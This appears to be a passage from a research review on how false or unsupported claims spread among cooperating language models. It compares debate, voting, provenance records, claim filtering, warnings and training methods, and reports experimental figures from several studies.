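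The result changed when two or three copies were misinformed. A vote then mostly counts the same error several times, while discussion gives the models a chance to correct it. With GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, debate beat the separate vote on all three tasks, by up to 24 points. Debate also helped Llama 3.3 70B on the moral questions and, when all three copies were misinformed, on the factual ones. On the common-sense questions, however, Llama's debate scored about 7 points lower than its vote. Llama was usually the least affected by a false passage when it worked alone, so a model that resists misinformation better on its own doesn't necessarily recover better through discussion.

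Fully misinformed groups recovered only partly, ending 16 to 45 points below a single copy that hadn't read the false passage. These figures are for unusually effective misinformation, because the debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed to support a wrong answer.

The misinformed copy had more chances to spread its answer because it disagreed with uninformed copies in 50 to 93% of pairs, whereas uninformed copies disagreed with each other in 7 to 39%. When two copies disagreed, an uninformed copy adopted the misinformed copy's answer no more often than it adopted another uninformed copy's. Other copies adopted the misinformed copy's answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62% of disagreements) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

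True information could also spread. On the common-sense questions, giving a correct passage to one copy produced 48 to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one copy produced only 25 to 28% of the corresponding loss. This is the opposite of the asymmetry that Qu and colleagues report, though the difference was smaller on factual questions and disappeared there for GLM. The models in this study were larger and exchanged reasons. Most uninformed copies were also right to begin with, so more of the group already agreed with a true passage than with a false one.

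### Votes and judges when everyone shares the error

The best decision procedure also depends on how many members are wrong. Becker and colleagues compared taking a final vote with using the last speaker's answer. With one misinformed copy, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate on the moral questions, largely because it kept a misinformed last speaker from deciding alone. With three, using the last speaker's answer was as accurate as voting or up to 9 points more accurate. A developer who doesn't know how many members are misinformed can't tell in advance which procedure is safer.

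Voting helps only if each voter is right more often than not. If each of five independent readers has a 70% chance of accepting an unsupported conclusion, the majority will accept it about 84% of the time. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, had five copies of a model vote on unsupported conclusions that individual models had accepted. The majority still accepted 59.6 to 75.0% of them, depending on the group of models.

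A judge that could read both the original material and the five copies' reports, including their reasoning and stated confidence, did little better. It still accepted 57.7 to 69.5%. The reports may have made it more likely to accept by presenting the missing link as established, although the study doesn't compare this judge with one that read only the original material. The five copies had all read the same material, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. To anyone who receives only the final decision, the claim appears to have passed a review.

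Becker and colleagues added a reviewer that listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed 2 to 25% of the final answers but never improved accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions for two of the three models. The reviewer ran after the debaters had already stated their solutions. Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline also benefited more from checks whose findings a later call could use, though its checks had the correct figures for comparison and this reviewer did not.

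### When discussion improves accuracy

In a debate, unlike a vote, one model with a good argument can change a wrong majority. Becker and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence, because they found gains in mostly misinformed groups and used a control that separates the effect of discussion from that of voting. Without misinformation, they found that debate and a separate vote were nearly always equally accurate. Discussion therefore seems most useful when the first majority is likely to be wrong but the models can still recognize a better answer.

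Whether models can see why others disagree also matters. Cho and colleagues tested groups of five copies of GPT-4o mini on difficult questions on which the copies were uncertain, and counted a group as right only if all five ended with the correct answer. One way of presenting the other copies' answers encouraged switching by including their reasons, listing those that disagreed first and describing the others as having graduate degrees. Another omitted the reasons and reversed the other two choices. Groups with the first presentation were right on 29% of questions, compared with 16% for the second, even though they reached unanimity less often (54% against 69%). When all five agreed, groups with the first presentation were right more than half the time, compared with less than a quarter for the second. The reasons probably contributed most, but the experiment changed all three features together.

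Debate among three models can also beat a single model. Yao and colleagues found that three copies of Qwen3-32B scored 72.1% on MMLU Pro, up from 66.5% for one, and that two Qwens and a Llama scored 73.0%. With a judge, the mixed group reached 74.2%. On CommonsenseQA, where one Qwen already scored 85.5%, the gain was at most about one point. The study doesn't compare these groups with a vote among three separate answers, so voting alone might account for part of the improvement.

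Differences in ability can help if the weaker models follow the stronger one. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, debate raised the MMLU accuracy of a group of one GPT-4o mini, one Llama and one Mistral from 57.8% to 63.4%. On GSM8K, a group of one GPT-4o mini and two Llamas rose from 88.4% to 92.8%. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that revision is more likely to improve an answer when a stronger model revises a weaker one's work. But GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K, so a developer who knew it was the strongest would have done better to use it alone. Such a debate is most useful when the developer doesn't know which model is strongest, or when different models are strongest on different questions.

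## Whether provenance records limit the spread of unsupported claims

The writing call in the free-bus pipeline might have treated the $24 million differently if it had known that the figure rested on a guess. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from, what supports it and who has passed it on. When the analysis call receives the ride count, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
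|---|---|
| Text | The city has about 40,000 paid bus rides a day. |
| Support status | Unsupported |
| Source | Estimate by the research call |
| Evidence | None (a search found no recent count) |
| History | Written by the research call, passed to the analysis call |

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested records with these five fields. Such a record shows only that nobody has found evidence for 40,000, not whether it is right.

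### Where to keep a claim's status

The simplest way to record a claim's status is to write it into the text, for example with the word "unverified". Every later model then has to keep that label when rewriting the text, and in Hu's tests, memory notes lost it 36 to 90% of the time. When a note marked an authorization as an unverified claim by another model, Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of risky actions and Qwen2.5-14B approved 9%, compared with 60% and 98% without that framing. Mistral-7B approved all of them either way. The label also reduced Llama's approval of harmless requests from 70% to 40%.

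Preserving the wording that states a claim's status isn't enough to stop later models from acting on the claim. Hu replaced a summarizer that preserved this wording in 59% of cases with one that preserved it in 98%. Two downstream models still approved 48% and 43% of the risky actions, only 10 points less than before, probably because the better summarizer often moved the caveat away from the claim. Naming the source was also less effective than stating the status. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky actions when the note called the authorization "requester-reported", compared with 16% when the note called it unverified.

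A developer can instead put the status in a separate field of a structured message and require each model to copy that field into its output. A model can still copy the field incorrectly, but a program can check the copy against the original, which is much harder to do with prose.

A claim's status is safest stored outside the model, so that the model rewrites only the text and ordinary software attaches the stored status to the result. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent memory that works this way. The platform records each memory's source, trust level and history, and nothing the model writes can change them. A statement in a memory that the user confirmed something has no effect unless the platform recorded a confirmation. A claim that draws on several sources gets no more authority than the least trusted of them.

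In tests by Xu and colleagues, the check that reads these fields let through no unauthorized high-risk actions. This largely follows from the design, because the check blocks high-risk actions unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation. The guarantee fails if the platform assigns the wrong labels. The check also restricts only what a claim can authorize, so a claim that the user confirmed can still be false.

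The software must also link each rewritten claim to its stored record. Xu and colleagues use explicit pointers where they exist and otherwise match identifiers such as accounts and files. Matching would be harder for a sentence like "free buses would strain the city's budget", which contains no such identifiers.

These records address a problem that *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) calls semantic laundering. A weakly supported claim crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and is then treated as strongly supported, although nobody has added an observation or a valid inference. This happened in Bronder's example, where a guess about a customer's plan later came back as a database entry. If its status had been stored outside the model, the guess would have come back labeled as a guess.

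### Five rewrites with and without a record

Cao and Dou tested the version in which models copy the fields. They used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim passed through five calls, and each call had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence or checked anything. Without records, the calls exchanged plain text. With records, they received the five fields and returned them as structured data.

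The models were Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In some chains, one model made all five calls. In the mixed chain, Qwen came first, followed by Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite. The researchers ran every claim three times in each chain.

A separate model judged whether the original claim followed from the rewrite and whether the rewrite followed from the original. If both did, the claim had kept its meaning. If only the original followed from the rewrite, the rewrite had added something. The table shows the results after the fifth call, in percent.

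| Result | One model, no record | One model, record | Mixed, no record | Mixed, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.67 | 96.95 | 31.33 | 95.73 |
| Added information | 14.67 | 0.49 | 28.93 | 0.67 |
| Lost information | 3.87 | 0.04 | 6.73 | 0.13 |
| Contradicted the original | 11.37 | 1.57 | 20.67 | 2.07 |
| Drifted to something else | 7.43 | 0.95 | 12.33 | 1.40 |

Cao and Dou also measured how much unsupported detail the calls added. They divided each text into small factual units, roughly one per clause, and calculated

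unsupported detail = (unsupported units) / max(all units, 1).

The maximum only prevents division by zero. A unit counts as unsupported if it follows from neither the original claim nor the available evidence. Suppose the original claim is that the city has 40,000 paid rides a day, and a later call repeats this and adds that ridership is growing. One of the two units is unsupported, so the score is 0.5. After five calls, records reduced the average score from 0.311 to 0.021 in the one-model chains and from 0.590 to 0.029 in the mixed chain.

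Claims changed meaning more at some rewrites than at others. In the one-model chains without records, about two thirds of the claims that ended up with a different meaning had changed by the first rewrite. In the mixed chain, the share of claims that still had their original meaning fell from 79% to 42% when Mistral rewrote them. The order of the models never changed, so the experiment can't show whether Mistral caused the drop or mixing models does harm in general.

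### A faithful copy of an unsupported claim

These results show that models can preserve a claim very well. But the framework doesn't verify or block anything, as Cao and Dou point out, so a false claim also arrives intact. The measure of unsupported detail can't detect this because it counts the original claim as support, so a pipeline that repeated a false claim word for word five times would get a perfect score of 0.

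The measures can penalize corrections, because a model's output counts as contradicting the original even when it correctly identifies a claim as false. Provenance records reduced contradictions from 11.37% to 1.57% in the one-model chains. Some of those contradictions were presumably errors and others may have been corrections, but the study doesn't separate them.

It is also unclear how much the record itself contributed. The version with records changed the prompt and the output format as well as the information provided, and a field labeled as the claim's text may encourage a model to copy it. The first three models in the mixed chain seem to have done so, because with records all their outputs kept the original meaning and the measured distance from the original was 0.000. A test that used the same format but left out the status, source and evidence could show whether the provenance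 mattered. Cao and Dou didn't run one, but they list testing the individual components as future work.

The models didn't always copy the record correctly. In the one-model chains, all five fields passed the checks in 84 to 94% of outputs, depending on the stage. From these rates, the share of chains that kept a correct record at every stage must lie between about 52% and 84%. In the mixed chain, Mistral's rate was 64.6%. Granite, at the next stage, had a rate of 99.93%, but each stage is checked only against the record it receives, so Granite may have been copying records that were already wrong. Software that carries the fields outside the model would avoid these copying errors.

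In a real pipeline, later calls usually build on a claim rather than repeat it. The analysis call turns 40,000 rides into $24 million, a new claim that needs its own record. That record would have to list the ride count as an input and carry over its unsupported status, or the guess would look like a finding after the multiplication. The experiment didn't include a step like this. It also didn't ask any model to make a decision based on a claim, so it can't show whether readers who see "unsupported" make better decisions.

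### Tracking claims through a group of models

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, combined records with checks and tested whether they stop a false claim. They first model a group as a graph in which an arrow runs from each model to every model that reads its messages. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that model i relies on a particular false claim in round t. In the next round, this becomes

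sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

The product runs over all models j that model i reads. β is the chance that one model relying on the claim makes a reader rely on it too, and δ is the chance that a model stops relying on it. The first term covers models that already rely on the claim and keep doing so. The second term covers models that don't yet rely on it and take it from at least one of the models they read.

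While the claim is still rare, each round multiplies its presence by about 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the graph, a measure of how strongly its connections feed back into each other. The claim therefore spreads if

βρ > δ.

For five language models that all read each other, ρ is 4. Xie and colleagues estimated β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for such a group, which makes βρ 1.48. This is far above δ, so the mathematical model predicts rapid spread.

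The criterion doesn't work for a one-way pipeline, because a claim can travel down a chain without multiplying. No message returns to an earlier model, so ρ is 0 and the criterion predicts no growth, however readily the models accept each other's claims. Yet in Xie and colleagues' own chain of five models, a test phrase reached 92% of the models on average. They describe a related risk score as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor, but even that description seems too favorable for pipelines.

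One defense is a program that intercepts every message and splits it into individual claims. It compares each claim with a graph of earlier claims, their sources and the relations between them, then labels it green, red or yellow. Green claims follow from confirmed ones and pass. Red claims contradict confirmed ones, so the program returns the message to the model that wrote it, along with the conflicting evidence. Yellow claims neither follow from confirmed claims nor contradict them. In the fast mode, the program forwards yellow claims with a warning tag. The balanced mode verifies those from influential models, such as a coordinator, and the strict mode verifies all of them, using a knowledge base and GPT-4o mini.

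The table shows averages over three frameworks, and the researchers introduced one error in each run. In self-review, each model checks its own message before sending it. The message filter is an existing tool that evaluates whole messages.

| Defense | Final result free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
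| Message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The message filter often kept the error out by preventing the models from finishing the task. Claim tracking rarely prevented them from finishing, presumably because it can reject one claim without discarding the rest of the message. But the strict mode used 4.5 times as many tokens per usable result as self-review.

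Xie and colleagues removed parts of the strict mode one at a time to see which mattered. With no defense, 2.2% of final results were free of the error. The figure was 3.1% when the program labeled and verified claims but didn't block any, and 14.4% when it split messages but didn't screen or verify the claims. So tracking achieved little unless the program also judged the claims and acted on its verdicts. Singh and Pawar's final check had a similar weakness because it could find errors, but no later call could correct them.

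The fast mode blocks only claims that contradict confirmed facts, so its 89% depends on the system already having the right facts. It couldn't block the claim of 40,000 rides if nobody had confirmed a passenger count. The researchers also knew which error to look for in each run, and models' own mistakes may be less likely to contradict a confirmed fact. The 89% therefore doesn't establish that records generally work almost as well without verification.

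### Grading everyone who passed a claim on

A record of who handled a claim is more useful if the reader also knows how reliable they are. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) takes a method for grading reliability from the Islamic study of hadith, reports about what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. People passed these reports on for generations, so scholars attached a chain of transmitters to each report and graded every transmitter's integrity and precision. They examined the content separately, because a report with a good chain can still have a defective text.

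In Raja's version, the transmitters are sources, programs that extract text, and models. Each gets a grade for each subject area, from "reliable" to "rejected", and a new model version starts without a grade. A chain is only as good as its weakest transmitter, and a chain with a gap counts as weak. A claim can move up a grade if an independent chain also supports it.

The system then compares the claim with what it has already stored. In one of Raja's examples, it takes from a physics textbook the claim that a photon's momentum is h/λ (Planck's constant divided by the wavelength). The source is reliable, but two of the model steps have no grade yet, and an existing page gives momentum as mass times velocity. Because of the contradiction, the system sends the claim to a human, who notes on both pages that each formula is right in its own domain.

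The weakest-link rule is stricter than trusting the last model's confidence, but it doesn't account for how errors accumulate. It gives a chain of ten equally reliable transmitters the same grade as a single transmitter. Raja recognizes part of this problem, noting that two passes through the same error-prone step are worse than one.

Counting independent chains is also difficult. Raja's program doesn't count chains as independent if they share a transmitter, a model family or an original source. But Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so two chains can pass these tests and still make the same mistake.

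Raja tested the method on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. A program corrupted some of them, at a different rate for each of four simulated transmitters. The system quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected transmitter, as its rules require. Finding the unreliable transmitters from audits was harder. The system graded three of the four correctly, including one with an error rate of 15%, but never graded the worst, which had an error rate of 18%. Raja's explanation is that too few of the audited claims came from that transmitter. This is puzzling, because Raja also reports assigning transmitters to claims uniformly at random.

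The system released only 4.8% of the claims, and none of those were corrupted. Its content checker compared little more than the wording of two claims and judged most claims unverifiable, so they went to human review. The comparison method released at least 20% of the claims, with an error rate of about 15%. Raja calls the result inconclusive, since a system that releases very few claims will easily make few mistakes. The test shows that the grading rules work as designed, but not that they lead to better decisions than a simpler method that releases equally few claims.

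### What agent systems record now

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording what agents do. General monitoring tools such as AgentOps and AgentTrace keep structured logs of each run. Fact-checking tools such as FActScore link individual claims to supporting text, but mostly after the answer is finished and only for retrieved documents. Security systems such as Fides track whether untrusted data reaches a sensitive action. Few systems combine these functions, so a developer may know every step an agent took and still not know what supports a particular sentence in its report.

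Provenance records can capture some relations much more easily than others. Software can log that a call read a document. To learn whether the document changed the output, someone has to run the call again without it or trace the flow of information in some other way. To learn whether the document supports the output, a person or a model has to compare the two. Wang and colleagues stress that influence does not imply support, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it.

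Records that models provide about themselves, such as citations, are the weakest, because a model can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. The reliability of a support status therefore depends on who or what assigned it. Cao and Dou could take support statuses from the FEVER labels, but a pipeline has to produce its own. If the research call had labeled its guess "supported", the writing call would have been more misled than with no record, even if every later call had copied the record perfectly.

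In their survey, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to final action. They also found no reports that the systems they reviewed protect their logs from later changes, so an outside auditor has to trust whoever keeps the logs. They selected works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some systems.

### Whether records make answers more accurate

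Cao and Dou measured how faithfully models pass on a claim, and Xie and colleagues measured how often a system keeps out a known error. Raja showed that a system can trace each rejected claim to the grade responsible. None of them measured whether a record helps a model answer correctly when working with uncertain claims. The best evidence on accuracy comes from long-term memory, where a program uses the record to find the original text.

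In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that stores short summaries with links to the original pages of a conversation. A summary might reduce a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", which is too vague to answer a user's question about whether a snack is safe. A small model therefore checks whether the summaries are enough to answer each question. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages and can then search the others.

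On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the system answered 75.5% correctly with summaries alone and 87.3% when it always used the original pages. When it opened them only as needed, it scored 85.1% and read less than half as much text. To isolate the effect of the links, Zhu and colleagues removed them but still let the system search the original pages. Overall accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 83.6%. On questions where the system went back to the originals, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.5%, and on the others it didn't change. Most of the improvement over summaries alone therefore came from access to the originals, and the links added a little by helping the system find the right page.

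*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in which every stored claim must point to the exact text that supports it. With GPT-4.1 mini, the system averaged 48.3 on one benchmark, compared with 40.7 for the best of five other systems. Its lead was larger on questions that the model should decline to answer because the conversation doesn't contain the information (37.5 against 25.0). But the system also searches for and selects memories differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pointers contributed.

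In both systems, records point to sources that exist and contain the answers to most questions. But the link from the 40,000 rides leads back to a search that found no recent count. Following it would give the writing call a reason to leave out the $24 million or present it as a guess, though not a better number. A model that receives the record may still not act on that reason.

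## Whether warnings, filtering and training make models suitably skeptical

Developers can try to make a receiving model more skeptical with instructions or training, or they can remove messages that look wrong before the model reads them. In each case, they want the model to reject wrong messages and keep accepting right ones.

### Two ways to fail

A receiver can give up a right answer after a wrong message, or keep a wrong answer after a right message. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* measures both with two rates:

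resistance = right answers kept / right answers challenged by a wrong message

receptivity = wrong answers corrected / wrong answers challenged by a right message

The two error rates are the share of right answers that the model loses (1 − resistance) and the share of corrections that it misses (1 − receptivity).

A model that ignores every message has a resistance of 100% and a receptivity of 0%. It would get a perfect score in an experiment that sends only wrong messages. But if it answers 70% of questions correctly alone and the upstream model answers 85% correctly, it would be 15 percentage points more accurate if it copied every message. A model that copies everything has the opposite scores, 0% and 100%. Neither model judges the messages, so a remedy clearly improves judgment only if it raises one rate without lowering the other.

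The study tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after the prompt claimed that four other models all gave the same answer. On MMLU, the models kept 74.9% of their right answers and corrected 59.6% of their wrong ones. On SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, they kept only 17.8% and corrected 94.3%. A model has few ways to check its memory of an obscure fact, so following the group is often reasonable on such questions.

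Low resistance can also overstate a model's gullibility, because some right answers are lucky guesses. The researchers estimate that guesses make up roughly 12% of the right answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A model that abandons a lucky guess when four others disagree loses a point, even though it had no knowledge to support that answer.

### Instructions that trade one error for the other

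The researchers then tried several methods of making the models more independent. The table shows how five of these methods changed the two rates, in percentage points.

| Method | Resistance, MMLU | Receptivity, MMLU | Resistance, GPQA | Receptivity, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a dissenter with another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Give the model a confident, independent persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
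| Ask it to reflect | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Ask it to switch only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Ask it to reason before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

The first four methods required models to answer immediately, and every gain in resistance came with a larger loss of receptivity. When the researchers plotted the average results of such methods, the points lay close to a single downward line on each benchmark. A line through six points would be weak evidence alone, but the same trade-off appeared within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two benchmarks.

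The researchers wrote the fourth instruction to avoid this trade-off. It favors neither the group's answer nor the model's own, but it still reduced receptivity about twice as much as it increased resistance. They explain that a wrong answer from the group looks the same to the model as a right one, so an instruction can change only how readily the model switches to either.

Whether such a trade pays depends on how often messages are wrong. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly alone, and a share *w* of messages is wrong, regardless of whether the model is right. On the MMLU figures, asking it to reflect changes its accuracy by

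*w* × 0.75 × 7.9 − (1 − *w*) × 0.25 × 15.3 percentage points.

The instruction helps on balance only if more than about 39% of messages are wrong, so it would do more harm than good for a receiver whose source is mostly reliable.

Reasoning before answering gives the model new information if it can work out the answer. On MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. On subjects that mostly require recall, neither rate changed measurably. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, but an independent rater who knew only the criterion classified 56 of the 57 the same way. The gain in receptivity is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points. The researchers expect a search or a tool could help similarly on questions of fact, but they didn't test this.

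A dissenter also helped mainly when it was correct. With one correct dissenter, the models adopted the group's wrong answer on 15.3% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly alone, compared with 22.8% when the group was unanimous. A developer can't deliberately add a correct dissenter without already knowing the answer.

### Warnings and the promise of a reward

Gong and colleagues tested warnings in their handoff experiment, where the receiver had evidence of its own. They tried a general warning that the upstream message might contain errors, and a specific one that named the wrong answer and the evidence that contradicted it. The specific warning produced statistically significant gains on both BIRD and LBMusique, and the general warning helped less. A warning about an invented conflict didn't help, so the receivers were responding to the warning's content and not just to its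 cautious tone.

However, someone can write the specific warning only after finding the error, and the researchers used the known answers to find it. Their result shows that a receiving model can use a good correction, not that it is skeptical without one. The ordinary BIRD prompt already warned that the draft might be wrong, yet wrong drafts still turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

Another instruction stated that the evidence "takes precedence over the draft". On HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini gave up 25.0% of its correct answers with this instruction and 26.6% without it. The rates were 10.9% and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 5.7% and 4.3% for Kimi K2.6. None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference for DeepSeek was three answers out of 64, so the test can't rule out a small benefit.

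Wynn and colleagues told the models in their debates that they would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and instructed them to maximize the total. They did this because political scientists have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they can earn money for being right. The payoff didn't significantly reduce how often the models abandoned correct answers, and in many cases they did so more often.

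Paying people can get them to give the right answer if they know it but prefer to give another. A model that finds a wrong argument convincing doesn't know the right answer, and a promised payoff doesn't help it find the flaw. But the experiment can't show whether this was the reason, because the models may not respond to imaginary payoffs as people respond to money.

### When removing a message pays

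A developer can also use a detector to flag messages that are probably wrong and remove them before the receiver reads them. Removing a wrong message raises the receiver's average score by some amount *g*, while removing a right one lowers it by *l*. If a share *p* of the flagged messages really is wrong, the average effect of removing a flagged message is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*.

The share *p* is the detector's precision. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even precision:

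*p* = *l* / (*l* + *g*).

For GPT-4o mini on BIRD, Gong and colleagues measured a gain of 10.9 points and a loss of 20.7. The formula gives 20.7 / 31.6, or about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain was 1.7 points and the loss 25.4, which gives 25.4 / 27.1, or about 94%. Both percentages match the thresholds the researchers report.

The study also tested a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it the upstream message and the receiver's evidence. The table compares its precision with the break-even level and shows the receiver's score with and without the filter. The loss and break-even level for LBMusique follow from the study's published averages.

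| | BIRD | LBMusique | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream answers that were wrong | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| Gain from removing a wrong message (points) | 10.9 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Loss from removing a right message (points) | 20.7 | 18.9 | 25.4 |
| Break-even precision | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| Detector's precision | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Score without filter | 40.0 | 53.9 | 74.2 |
| Score with filter | 46.0 | 55.3 | 73.0 |

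Filtering helped on the two benchmarks where the detector was precise enough and hurt slightly on the third, as expected from the formula. But the changes were small, and simply rerunning the same receiver on the flagged BIRD questions also raised its score to 44.7. Some of the gain on BIRD may have come from the second attempt rather than from removing the message.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the detector's precision fell mainly because only 16 messages were wrong, and it caught seven of them. It wrongly flagged 13 of the 104 right messages (12.5%), which is not much worse than 5 of 58 on BIRD (9%). Filtering is therefore harder to justify when the upstream model is more reliable, because a larger share of the flagged messages will be right.

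The 94% threshold is also very uncertain, since the gain of 1.7 points comes from just those 16 questions. If the true gain were 5 points, the threshold would be about 84%. Removing the wrong message gained little because GPT-4o mini could solve few of these questions even without it.

A wrong message can be worth keeping. On LBMusique, Kimi K2.6's wrong messages helped the receiver on average (*g* was negative), so filtering them out with a perfect detector of wrong answers would have lowered the receiver's score.

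### Replacing the receiver

Gong and colleagues gained more by both removing the message and passing the question to a different model. On questions with wrong upstream answers, removing the message raised the score by 2 to 11 points, and switching models added another 11 to 24. When they used the real detector to trigger both steps, the score rose from 40.0 to 49.3 on BIRD and from 53.9 to 61.4 on LBMusique.

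Most of the benefit seems to come from using a more capable model. The researchers tried eight replacement receivers on the 92 BIRD questions with wrong drafts, and a model's accuracy when working alone explained 77% of the variation in how much it helped. A replacement from the same company also helped. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate as GPT-4o mini on BIRD overall, yet replacing GPT-4o mini with it and removing the message raised the score by 17.4 points, compared with 10.9 for removing the message alone.

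That extra gain probably arose because GPT-4o mini had written the drafts, so it had already failed all of these questions once. Another model with the same overall accuracy should do better on them, because it makes some of its mistakes on other questions. Developers who already have a capable replacement may do better to use it from the start, unless it is much more expensive.

### Training models to resist and accept

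Training could improve a receiver's judgment directly, but it can also make the model stubborn without improving its judgment. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compared training models only to resist persuasion with training them both to resist and to accept it.

The researchers had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model gave several responses under prompts to persuade in different ways or to be more or less open to persuasion. This produced a tree of possible conversations. A response scored one point if it contained the right answer, plus one for every right answer in the turns that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two responses. One version learned only from examples of rightly resisting persuasion, another only from examples of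 rightly accepting it, and a third from an equal mix.

The tests used new trivia dialogues. In half the tests, a right answer was challenged with a wrong one, and in the other half, a wrong answer was challenged with a right one. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the model ended with the right answer.

| Model | Training | Challenged by a wrong answer | Challenged by a right answer |
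|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Resist only | 64.7 | 22.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training only for resistance made all three models miss most corrections. In the largest model, it didn't even increase resistance, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Balanced training raised both resistance and receptivity in the two Llama models. In Mistral, it raised resistance by 28 points and lowered receptivity by 6, a much better tradeoff than any of the instructions achieved.

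To learn what made the balanced 8B model switch answers, the researchers tried to predict its choices. The probabilities the model gave its own answer and the other one predicted 96% of them. Including the uncertainty of the model's answers or how confident the two responses sounded didn't improve the predictions much. The training apparently taught the model to choose whichever answer it found more plausible. This works for trivia, where models often recognize a right answer that they failed to produce. It would help little in judging the number of daily bus passengers, because 25,000 and 40,000 are both plausible.

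Balanced training also made a mixed team more reliable. When a 70B model without this training worked with an 8B model, the team was 8.7 points less accurate if the 70B model answered first, because it was then also the first to read the other's answer and reconsider. When the 70B model had the training, the order mattered much less.

### Reinforcement learning among misleading peers

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tested training in a simulated quiz with several other participants. Its benchmark, KAIROS, first records a model's answer to each question. It then adds simulated participants who repeat that answer or give a different one, which may be right or wrong. The prompt also includes earlier rounds, which vary in how often the participants agreed with the model.

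The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce the correct answers to 10,000 example questions. In reinforcement learning, each model tried several answers to a question, and the training made the better ones more likely. The best version of reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers and let the models reason freely. On average, models trained this way answered 65.6% of questions correctly when alone and 60.7% with the other participants. After supervised fine-tuning, the average in the quiz was 44.2%.

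Fine-tuning apparently taught the models to copy the group's answer. After it, Qwen2.5-7B kept all its right answers when the rest of the group agreed, and the 3B Llama model corrected 94.5% of its wrong answers when the rest of the group gave the right one. But when the group gave a plausible wrong answer, fine-tuned models could do worse than models that had not been fine-tuned. A model that only repeated the group's answer would show the same pattern.

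Reinforcement learning barely changed how well the models resisted wrong answers from other participants, and it made them somewhat better at correcting their own errors. When the other participants gave Qwen2.5-14B the most tempting wrong answer, it kept 57.7% of its right answers after training, up from 54.0%. Most of the improvement in the final score therefore seems to come from knowing more answers at the start rather than from judging the other participants better.

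The paper is inconsistent about how this training affected robustness to the group. The abstract reports that robustness fell compared with the untrained models, while the results section describes the best version as comparable to them. The measure, the relative change in accuracy when the model sees the group's answers, is also flawed because it depends on how accurate the model is without them. If a model keeps 85% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, seeing the group's answers raises its accuracy from 50% to 57.5%. If better training raises its accuracy without the group to 80%, seeing the group's answers lowers it to 74% at the same two rates, so the model would appear less robust even though its response to the group hasn't changed.

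### Learning whom to trust

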